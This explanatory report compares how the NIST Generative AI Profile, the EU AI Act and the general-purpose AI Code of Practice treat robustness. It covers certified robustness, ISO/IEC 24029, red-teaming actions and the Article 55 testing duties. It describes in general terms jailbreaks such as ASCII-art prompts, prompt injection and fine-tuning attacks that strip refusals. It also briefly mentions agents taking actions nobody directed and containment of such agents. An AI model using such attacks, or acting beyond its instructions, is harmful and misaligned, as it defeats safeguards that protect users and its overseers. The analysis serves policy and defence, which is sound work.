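# How the NIST Generative AI Profile, the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treat robustness

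## What does robustness mean, and what does a perturbation guarantee promise?

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as intended when conditions or inputs change. In machine learning, the word covers two different problems. A model may receive inputs unlike its training data, such as a medical scan in which the patient lies at a slightly different angle, or someone may deliberately choose an input to make it fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats these as separate research problems. Standards for neural networks and much of the research literature use a narrower definition that can be checked mathematically: the output should stay the same when the input changes by a bounded amount.

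Three documents on generative and general-purpose AI use the word "robustness" more loosely. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), or the Profile, is a voluntary companion to the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists twelve risks and suggests actions for managing them. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. Systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under Article 55(2), these providers may rely on the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard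 appears.

### Local robustness of a classifier

Let f be a classifier, a function that gives each input x one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "aeroplane". The classifier is locally robust at x, with tolerance ε, if

f(x') = f(x) for every x' with ||x' − x|| ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance between two inputs. With the ℓ2 norm, this is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any single value. The definition covers every point in the ball around x, including the one an attacker would pick. It doesn't require f(x) to be the right label, and it applies only to the one input x, so each additional picture needs its own check.

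Researchers chose small balls because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network changes its answer. If a picture of a car still looks like a car, "car" is still the right answer, so a change of label inside the ball must be a mistake. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness within the ball as necessary but not sufficient for security, and useful mainly because it let researchers compare methods numerically.

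The easiest way to test a claim of local robustness is to run an attack algorithm against the classifier and see whether it finds a label change inside the ball. If it finds one, the claim is false; otherwise, the tester has learned only that this attack failed. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and co-workers later circumvented thirteen published defences by designing attacks for each one.

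A formal proof treats the network as a mathematical function and covers every point in the ball at once. Exact methods determine whether a label-changing perturbation exists. Conservative methods either certify that none exists or give no answer, sometimes even when the network is robust. Large networks are difficult to verify. In 2019 exact methods had not handled networks larger than about 100,000 activations, and in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still listed scale, the computation required and the restricted set of supported operations as limits.

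A statistical certificate lies between a formal proof and an empirical test. It rests on a theorem, as a proof does, but one quantity in the theorem is estimated by random sampling, so the conclusion has a small, known probability of being wrong. A perturbation guarantee is either a formal proof or a statistical certificate, so an empirical test, however thorough, does not provide one.

### A worked certificate

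The best-known statistical certificate comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which builds a second classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often.

Suppose f returns the leading label on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB. The theorem then states that g returns the same label for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

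R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a standard normal variable's values fall below 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the bracket is about 4.65, and multiplying it by σ/2 gives a radius of about 1.16.

The reason is easiest to see with two labels. If someone shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. We know only that f gave the leading label to 99% of the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all the classifiers for which this is true, the one that does worst on the new cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. It still gives the leading label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ||δ||/σ). For a shift of length 1.0, that is Φ(0.33), or about 63%, so the label keeps its majority. At 1.16 the probability falls to one half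 and the guarantee stops. The bound is tight because nobody can certify a larger ball without knowing more about f than these probabilities.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius. They then set pB to 1 − pA. At that confidence level, a lower bound of 0.99 takes nearly 700 noisy copies if all of them get the same label. The number of copies needed rises quickly with the radius, and a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 even when f gives every copy the same label. Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took 110 seconds.

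A radius of 1.16 means that, at the stated confidence, no attacker can change g's label for this picture with a perturbation shorter than 1.16, whatever algorithm or computing power they use. No amount of attack testing can establish this. But the guarantee covers only small changes. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation of 1.16 changes each value by less than one step. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees can change it by much more than 1.16, although any person would still call it the same car.

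The promise attaches to g, and f without the noise may be as fragile as before. The label that g holds on to may be wrong. For that reason Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that g both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
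| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Adding more noise increases the certified radius but reduces accuracy. The program that runs in practice also differs from g, because it estimates the majority from a limited sample and abstains when the vote is close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote towards a tie and make the program abstain at a high rate. The theorem still holds, but the user gets no answer.

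### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks of an assessor

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have adopted this way of thinking in a series on neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that surveys methods. It defines robustness broadly as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", and expressly includes hardware failure.

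Part 1 describes a six-step workflow. The assessor states the robustness goals and picks the metrics for judging them, plans the tests in a written protocol, runs them, analyses the results with those metrics, interprets the analysis, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the assessor returns to an earlier step. "Robust to inputs dissimilar to the training data" is too vague a goal on its own, because the same network could pass or fail depending on which inputs the tester had in mind. A usable goal also specifies the domain and the metrics.

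For evidence, ISO/IEC 24029-1 offers statistical, formal and empirical methods and expects assessors to combine them. The statistical method is a comparison. Measure performance on a reference dataset, measure it again on data that represent the changed conditions, and call the system robust if the drop is small enough. How small is for the organisation to settle. Formal methods prove a property over a domain. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, and another team may not be able to reproduce the result. (Cohen and colleagues use "empirical" for any defence without a proof, which would take in the statistical comparison too.)

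Part 1 also distinguishes robustness from stability, the extent to which the output changes when the input does. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "car" has a perfect perturbation guarantee at any radius but is useless. Part 1 still treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness because it makes the outcome more predictable.

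Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard confined to formal methods. The assessor builds a mathematical model of the network, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and applies a tool such as a solver, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Several of the standard's requirements are worded with "shall". Clearly defined attributes must determine the domain, which is the set of inputs being considered. To prove that a network still performs on noisy inputs, the assessor must express a stability property, and the criterion for checking it must state at least the input values, the output values and the expected stability. A comparison of two networks is valid only if both perform the same task on the same domain with the same objective.

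ISO/IEC 24029-2 also covers properties other than stability. A sensitivity criterion limits how much the output may vary, a relevance criterion concerns which parts of the input drove the result, and a reachability criterion concerns whether a system acting in an environment can reach a forbidden state, such as a collision. The standard distinguishes local properties, which are tied to one test input, from global properties, which hold over all possible inputs. Its example of a local property is that a given picture of a car is still classified as "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The standard acknowledges that such a guarantee does not extend to other pictures. Global properties are stronger but harder to specify when single features, such as pixels, have no meaning on their own.

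Part 2 takes its examples mainly from medical imaging, the cameras and sensors of self-driving vehicles, face capture and aircraft collision avoidance. It also covers transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It describes a method for verifying them and warns that their self-attention layers are the hardest part. It suggests a maximum sentence length as a way to describe a domain of texts, and gives the set of all valid English sentences as its example of an unbounded domain. A third part, on statistical methods, is in draft as ISO/IEC 24029-3.

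The obstacle for generative AI is therefore the task more than the architecture. According to Part 2, a stability criterion relies on knowing the expected output beforehand, and the standard recommends such criteria for decisions such as classification and identification.

### Why the definition fits a text generator badly

A chatbot prompt usually has no single expected output. A model asked how to bring down a fever can give many good answers in different words, and if it samples its words at random, it may give two different answers to the same question. Taken literally, the condition f(x') = f(x) can then fail even when x' and x are identical. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that an evaluator has to compare whole distributions of possible responses. Someone must also decide which differences between those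 distributions matter.

The distance between two inputs is also an unreliable guide to whether the outputs should differ. Changing "mg" to "g" in a question about a dose removes one character but completely changes the right answer, so a model that gave the same output for both would be dangerous. Inputs that are far apart can also mean the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters, and the chatbot that refused the plain word then gives the harmful information. They put the semantic distance between the two prompts at zero, although the prompts are far apart as strings of characters, and the model should have treated them alike.

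The small ball also loses its purpose when a model must never produce certain outputs. In image classification, the correct label depends on the picture, so a model that changes its label when an attacker replaces a cat with a dog has made no error. Researchers needed a bound to rule out such swaps. A rule against giving bomb-making instructions applies to every prompt, so any input that elicits them is a failure, however much it differs from an innocent question. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful bound on the attacker in this setting.

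A general definition is still possible. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as 1 − sup Risk(a, f), where the supremum, in effect the maximum, is taken over all admissible attacks a. The formula is sound, but the difficulty lies in deciding which attacks are admissible and how to measure the risk of an output. If any text is admissible, nobody can search the whole set. Evaluators often use another language model to measure the risk, and Rando and colleagues list the problems with this: many such judges count every non-refusal as a successful attack even when the content is harmless, and a defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly without stopping the prompts on which the judge errs.

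### Attacks and safeguards

In practice, a list of known kinds of attack replaces the ε-ball. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. Role-play, persuasion over several turns and strings of seeming gibberish have all worked. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it behaves in unintended ways. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to applications joining untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In a direct injection, the user types the instructions. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in material that the model retrieves, such as a web page or an email, and the user may be the victim.

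A fine-tuning attack changes the model rather than the input, training it further until its safeguards weaken or disappear. The classical definition of robustness does not cover this. An attacker allowed to retrain an image classifier could simply train it to give wrong answers, which would be an unsurprising result. An attacker retraining a language model can accept some damage to its general abilities as long as it outputs the forbidden information, so the attack is realistic wherever outsiders can retrain the model.

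Developers defend against these attacks with safety mitigations, also called safeguards, which limit harmful behaviour. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting who has access. Some safeguards, such as input filters and access limits, lie outside the neural network, so a theorem about the network alone would not cover them. Testers probe safeguards by red-teaming, the best-known form of adversarial testing, in which people or automated tools play the attacker and look for failures. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated test procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* names reducing that rate as the principal challenge for improving adversarial robustness. The rate covers only the attempts testers made, whereas Cohen's 1.16 covers every perturbation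 inside the ball, including those nobody has tried.

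## What does the NIST Generative AI Profile ask for on robustness?

The Profile mostly asks organisations to check that their safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. It lets each organisation decide how hard to test them and what result is good enough.

### How the Profile extends the Framework

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. It has four functions. Govern deals with policies and responsibilities, Map with the setting and its risks, Measure with testing, and Manage with the response. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome. Measure 2.7, for instance, describes an organisation evaluating and documenting the security and resilience of its system, but does not specify how. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states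 that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations need not take them in order.

A profile adapts these outcomes to a particular setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile describes twelve risks, including confabulation (false content stated with confidence), harmful bias, weaknesses in information security, and easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It then lists slightly more than 200 suggested actions in tables. Each action has a code and tags for the risks it addresses. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7, and codes for the other functions begin with GV, MP or MG. All the actions are voluntary, and one that suits a developer may be irrelevant to a company that only deploys the system.

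The Profile's coverage is uneven. The public working group behind it concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from). NIST therefore left out some of the Framework's subcategories and addressed provenance under unexpected ones. For example, three of the nine actions under Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, are about provenance or the authenticity of content.

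### What the Framework means by robustness

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the Framework, treats robustness and generalizability as the same property, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The wording comes from the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, and NIST adds that the circumstances include unanticipated uses. A robust system should also limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting, which a perturbation guarantee does not require. For example, a medical chatbot asked a question in a language it handles badly would be more robust in the Framework's sense if it referred the user to a doctor than if it guessed.

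The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 has almost the same phrase about maintaining a level of performance, but it also names formal and statistical methods for demonstrating this under locally varying conditions. The Framework names no method, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement.

NIST places robustness under the characteristic "valid and reliable", alongside accuracy, and notes that the two can be in tension, as they were in Cohen's smoothed classifiers. It covers attacks mainly under a separate characteristic, "secure and resilient", whose common concerns include adversarial examples, data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model theft. Resilience means withstanding unexpected adverse events, or returning to normal afterwards. NIST says it is related to robustness and also covers adversarial use, abuse and misuse of a model.

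The Framework therefore treats adversarial examples, which gave researchers their mathematical definition of robustness, as a security problem. This makes little practical difference when testing an image classifier, but it matters more for a chatbot. A company could show that its model resists jailbreaks and report good results under "secure and resilient" without knowing whether the answers stay correct when customers ask questions in unfamiliar ways.

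### Where robustness appears in the Profile

The Profile does not define robustness or have a section on it. Two of its suggested actions concern the robustness of safeguards. GV-1.2-002 calls for policies to evaluate a system's risk-relevant capabilities and the "robustness of safety measures" before and after deployment, through internal and external evaluations. NIST tags this action with two risks, CBRN information and information security. MG-1.3-002 suggests monitoring the "robustness and effectiveness of risk controls and mitigation plans", for example by red-teaming, field testing or collecting user feedback.

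Measure 2.6, an outcome that NIST carried over from the Framework, covers the robustness of the system itself. Under this outcome, safety metrics should reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times when the system fails. But none of its seven actions includes a robustness metric. They cover topics such as harmful material in the training data, the safety of generated code and the handling of malicious requests. The closest to a robustness test is MS-2.6-007, which is about whether people can circumvent the safety measures.

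Measure 2.5 shows the shift most clearly. It covers the "valid and reliable" outcome, where one would expect robustness in the Framework's sense, and includes documenting the limits of the system's ability to generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. Under MS-2.5-001, organisations should avoid extrapolating performance from narrow or anecdotal assessments. Only one action under Measure 2.5, MS-2.5-006, mentions novel circumstances, and it is about reviewing the security and safety guardrails.

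Elsewhere NIST uses the word more loosely. It says that model collapse, in which models trained too heavily on synthetic data produce less varied outputs, threatens "the robustness of the model overall". Its action on model collapse, though, is to check how much of the training data is synthetic, not to check the outputs. NIST also says that errors in third-party components can affect accuracy and robustness downstream. In other passages it applies "robust" to things other than the model, and calls for robust evaluations, robust version control and robust (meaning durable) watermarks.

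Focusing on safeguards makes sense for a text generator because a ban on certain outputs applies to every prompt. However, a chatbot that refused every request would pass any jailbreak test and still be useless. MS-1.1-005 partly addresses this by pairing new ways of measuring risk with keeping the model's outputs valid, reliable and factually accurate.

### The testing actions

Six suggested actions contain most of the adversarial testing:

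| Action | What the organisation does | Risk tags |
|---|---|---|
| MP-2.3-005 | Plans regular adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities and possible manipulation or misuse | Information security |
| MP-5.1-005 | Runs adversarial role-play, red-teaming or chaos testing to find unforeseen failures | Information security |
| MS-2.6-007 | Regularly evaluates how vulnerable the system is to circumvention of its safety measures | CBRN; information security |
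| MS-2.7-007 | Red-teams the system against a list of attacks and abuses | Information security; harmful bias; dangerous content |
| MS-2.7-008 | Verifies that fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls | Information integrity; information security; dangerous content |
| MS-4.2-001 | Tests adversarially at regular intervals to map and measure risks, including attempts to defeat provenance techniques | Information integrity; information security |

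All six actions are tagged for information security and none for confabulation, so wrong answers to ordinary users are not their main target. An open-ended exercise under MP-5.1-005 might still find some.

The two MP actions belong to the Map function, whose aim is to discover what could go wrong. In chaos testing, which comes from software engineering, the tester breaks part of a system on purpose, say by cutting off the database that a chatbot searches, and watches how the rest responds. In a role-playing exercise, one team might act as fraudsters. Since nobody knows the failures beforehand, the natural result is a list of problems.

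Although the MS actions belong to the Measure function, MS-2.6-007 is a single sentence that names no kinds of attack and gives no way to count successful ones. NIST asks for several of the actions to be repeated regularly, which makes sense because both models and attacks change, but it sets no interval, so once a week and once a year would both qualify.

MS-2.7-007 is the most specific of the six. It covers using the model to attack other systems, for instance by writing malicious code or more convincing phishing emails, and attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection. It also covers older attacks on machine learning: adversarial examples and prompts, data poisoning, membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and sponge examples (inputs that use as much computing time or energy as possible).

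The Profile therefore still lists adversarial examples, but it gives no distance or norm for them and doesn't mention certificates. A company whose model reads images could search systematically for wrong answers within a fixed distance of an image, or it could briefly test the model on road signs with stickers on them, and either would count as red-teaming. A certificate like Cohen's would be stronger evidence than either test for the inputs it covers, but the Profile neither rules out nor encourages certificates.

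The attacks on the list also threaten different things. Membership inference threatens privacy, model extraction threatens trade secrets, and a system that resists both may still give out bomb-making instructions. A single verdict on "resilience" would hide these differences, so the results are only useful if the company reports them separately for each attack.

MS-2.7-008 covers changes to the model as well as to its input. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on insurance questions may unintentionally weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into it. The company can check for this by running the same attacks before and after fine-tuning. A fine-tuning attack by someone who has downloaded the model is harder to deal with, because the developer cannot inspect what people do with their copies. The developer can only try such an attack itself before release, which MS-2.7-008 neither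 calls for nor excludes.

In a related action, MS-2.6-003, the Profile suggests re-evaluating the safety features of fine-tuned models when the risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance. This is close to circular, because the organisation may not find out that the risk has grown unless it re-evaluates the model.

### Four kinds of red team

In Appendix A, NIST describes four ways to staff a red team, which often works in a controlled environment and together with the developers.

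A general-public team is made up of ordinary users, who bring their own experience and may receive instructions. NIST considers such teams more effective when they are large. An expert team is made up of specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity. Where specialists are hard to recruit, a combined team can be used, in which members of the public write prompts and experts modify or verify them. A human–AI team uses generative AI alongside people, which can cost less than using people alone. NIST adds that people and AI may each be better at bringing out different types of harm.

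The choice of testers affects what a test can find. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot would help someone make a toxin. A thousand ordinary users might find many ways past the refusal, but few could tell whether the resulting instructions would work. A toxicologist could tell, but has time for far fewer attempts. An AI system can try thousands of variants overnight, but someone then has to judge the answers. NIST acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise, and says in MS-1.3-003 that the people running the exercise should not be directly involved in developing the same model. It sets no minimum number of people, attempts or hours, and does not specify what access to the model testers should have.

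NIST classes red-teaming as structured public feedback, along with field testing and methods such as focus groups. Of these, NIST says field testing with large groups of users is the one that can estimate how likely a harm is in real interactions. That seems right, because red-teamers look for failures, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

### NIST's doubts about the tests

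NIST warns that the available methods for testing models before release may be inadequate, and that organisations may apply them unsystematically or in conditions unlike those of actual use. Passing a professional licensing exam, for example, does not show that a model is reliable in that profession. NIST also warns that jailbreak tests may fail to assess validity or reliability systematically. A tester who finds ten jailbreaks has shown that the safeguard can fail in ten ways. The significance of that count, or of finding none, depends on how skilled the tester was and how long they searched.

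Laboratory results may not carry over to real-world use either. Testers tend to use benchmark datasets under controlled conditions, while real users have many different purposes. NIST expects models' sensitivity to how prompts are worded to widen this gap. It recommends using current testing practices until more rigorous ones mature.

Two less prominent actions address these doubts. MS-4.2-002 suggests evaluating the system in real-world scenarios to reveal problems that controlled tests miss. MS-2.13-001 suggests modelling the measurement error of each pre-deployment metric to show that it measures what it is supposed to. For an attack success rate, that could mean finding out how often an automated judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, one of the faults Rando and colleagues found in published evaluations. An organisation that did this well would have much better evidence than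 one that only ran the six tests in the table.

### No metric, attack budget or pass mark

The Profile doesn't set a metric for robustness, such as the attack success rate, or an attack budget, meaning the attempts, time, computing power and access that the attacker has. A tester would have to report both to make a jailbreak result about as precise as Cohen's certificate, which comes with a radius and a stated chance of error. The Profile also sets no pass mark for robustness, which anyone using the result to approve a release would need.

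Suppose two companies test the same chatbot. One gives a contractor two days with the public interface and reports that 1% of attacks succeeded. The other has specialists run automated attacks for a month and reports that 20% succeeded. Both companies have followed MS-2.6-007, but someone comparing their figures would trust the wrong report, because the higher figure comes from the better test.

The Profile lets organisations set their own numbers. GV-1.3-002 suggests that they set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and use them in a "go/no-go" decision on deployment, but an organisation could set its threshold at any level and still have taken the suggested action. MS-2.7-004 suggests identifying metrics for the effectiveness of security measures, such as bypasses and unauthorised access attempts.

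One could argue that the Profile should leave these choices to its users because it is voluntary and applies to every sector. It covers a novelist's writing assistant as well as a hospital's triage tool. A 1% attack success rate might be trivial for crude jokes but intolerable for weapons instructions, and any fixed number would soon be out of date as attackers improved.

This argument is convincing for the pass mark but much weaker for the metric and the budget. NIST could have suggested that everyone report the number of attempts and the testers' access without prescribing either. Similarly, ISO/IEC 24029-1 lets assessors choose their own goals and metrics but requires them to state them. The Profile is also more specific on bias than on robustness. MS-2.11-001 names benchmarks, including the Winogender schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. MS-2.11-002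 names fairness metrics such as demographic parity and equalised odds. A voluntary, cross-sector document can therefore name candidate metrics for jailbreaks too.

The missing detail matters more because of Texas House Bill 149 (Texas Legislature, 2025), which has regulated the development and use of AI systems since 1 January 2026. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, describes a defence for companies that substantially complied with the Profile or another recognised risk framework. The statute is narrower and ties this defence to violations that the company discovers through an internal review. A court may still have to decide whether a company that ran a single weak red-team exercise "substantially complied", and the Profile would give the judge little guidance.

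### Status and later guidance in 2026

NIST wrote the Profile to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this did not withdraw the Profile, which was always voluntary. In June 2026 NIST still listed the July 2024 edition on its website and said it was revising the underlying Framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended revising the Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Similar cuts to the Profile would affect its coverage of information integrity, bias and environmental risks more than its guidance on testing safeguards. NIST has also begun a separate profile for critical infrastructure and published a concept note for it in April 2026.

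An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. The new term in NIST's recent titles therefore does not refer to a new class of system.

Other NIST publications add detail that the Profile lacks. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Companies can use it to describe the attacker behind a result under MS-2.7-007, but like the Profile, it sets no pass mark. NIST also published a second draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of foundation models, in January 2025. The only robustness it covers is that of safeguards. Developers who follow it assess misuse risk, including attempts to bypass the safeguards, before they release a model.

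For security, NIST is extending its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. KPMG (2026) describes the preliminary draft, NIST IR 8596, as voluntary and as a complement to the AI Risk Management Framework. The draft is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, and NIST held online working sessions on it in 2026. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. *NIST AI 600-1*, an anonymous set of reference notes, records that an outline for predictive AI appeared in January 2026, while the versions for generative AI and agents had no date.

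Other recent NIST work is about what models can do. In July 2026, NIST unveiled a platform for grading models' performance in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In November, it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), about the extra ability that a model gives its user. Both belong with the "risk-relevant capabilities" in GV-1.2-002. Measuring uplift can help show how much damage a failed safeguard would allow, but it does not measure how easily the safeguard fails.

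NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes closer to addressing robustness. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. Under these practices, developers should validate and secure their monitors, and verify containment before they let an agent resume. These measures, too, concern the robustness of controls around the model. The definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it does not cover a successful prompt injection.

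In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems (NIST, 2026). The proof extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. This kind of argument favours the repeated testing in MS-2.6-007 and MS-4.2-001 over treating a one-time certification of a whole AI system as final. It does not contradict Cohen's theorem, which covers only a bounded set of changes to one input.

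The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026. It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether the framework includes the attack budget or pass mark that the Profile lacks.

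## What does the EU AI Act require of models with systemic risk?

The Profile is voluntary, but the EU AI Act is binding law. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. These duties are in Article 55, which does not use the word "robustness". Article 15 requires robustness by name, but it applies to high-risk AI systems.

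The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A European Commission FAQ, quoting recital 97, describes a model as an essential component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a chatbot is a system built on a large language model. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

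### Article 15: robustness of high-risk systems

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and Annex I covers products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Article 15 of the Act requires all of these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle.

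Paragraph 4 of the article covers failures that occur without an attack. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The provider can achieve this through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. For example, a hospital's triage tool might pass a patient to a nurse whenever its sensor readings conflict. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.

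Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attacks. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act therefore treats adversarial examples as a security problem, as NIST's Framework does. This affects compliance because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 to link it to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but must still meet the robustness requirements in paragraph 4 separately.

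Paragraph 5 refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties". This phrase clearly covers a stranger who puts a sticker on a road sign, but it is less clear whether it covers a customer who jailbreaks a system they are allowed to use.

Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but it does not set a distance, metric or pass mark for robustness. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness against which the provider tested and validated the system. The Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. A certificate like Cohen's could serve as evidence for a system that classifies medical images, although Article 15 doesn't require one. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found legal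 challenges and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and noted that earlier work had paid these provisions little attention.

### Which models Article 55 covers

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

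Article 52(1), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider can contest the presumption by showing that, given its actual capabilities, the model presents no systemic risk.

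The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its FAQ mentions autonomy and tool use as factors that can be decisive, which matters for models that power AI agents. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

None of these criteria measures how easily a model fails. A small model that is easy to jailbreak may therefore fall outside Article 55, while a larger one that is much harder to jailbreak falls under it because of its size. This makes sense for a law about large-scale harm, since a broken safeguard matters more when the model is more capable, but it means that Article 55 does not cover most weak safeguards on smaller models.

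The duties also apply when a provider offers a model only inside its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building a model into a system and offering that system counts as placing the model on the market. An exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties, but not if their model has systemic risk.

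A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. So if an insurer's fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's refusals, the insurer will usually have no duty under Article 55 to find out.

### The wording of the testing duty

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is a single sentence, and almost every phrase in it affects what a provider must do.

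The provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools". This can be read as requiring a written procedure precise enough for another team to repeat. That reading is more workable than one that accepts only protocols adopted by a standards body, which would have left the duty with little content when it began to apply in August 2025. For a jailbreak test, the procedure would include the prompts or the method for generating them, the number of attempts, the testers' access and the rule for judging an answer. The article doesn't list any of these.

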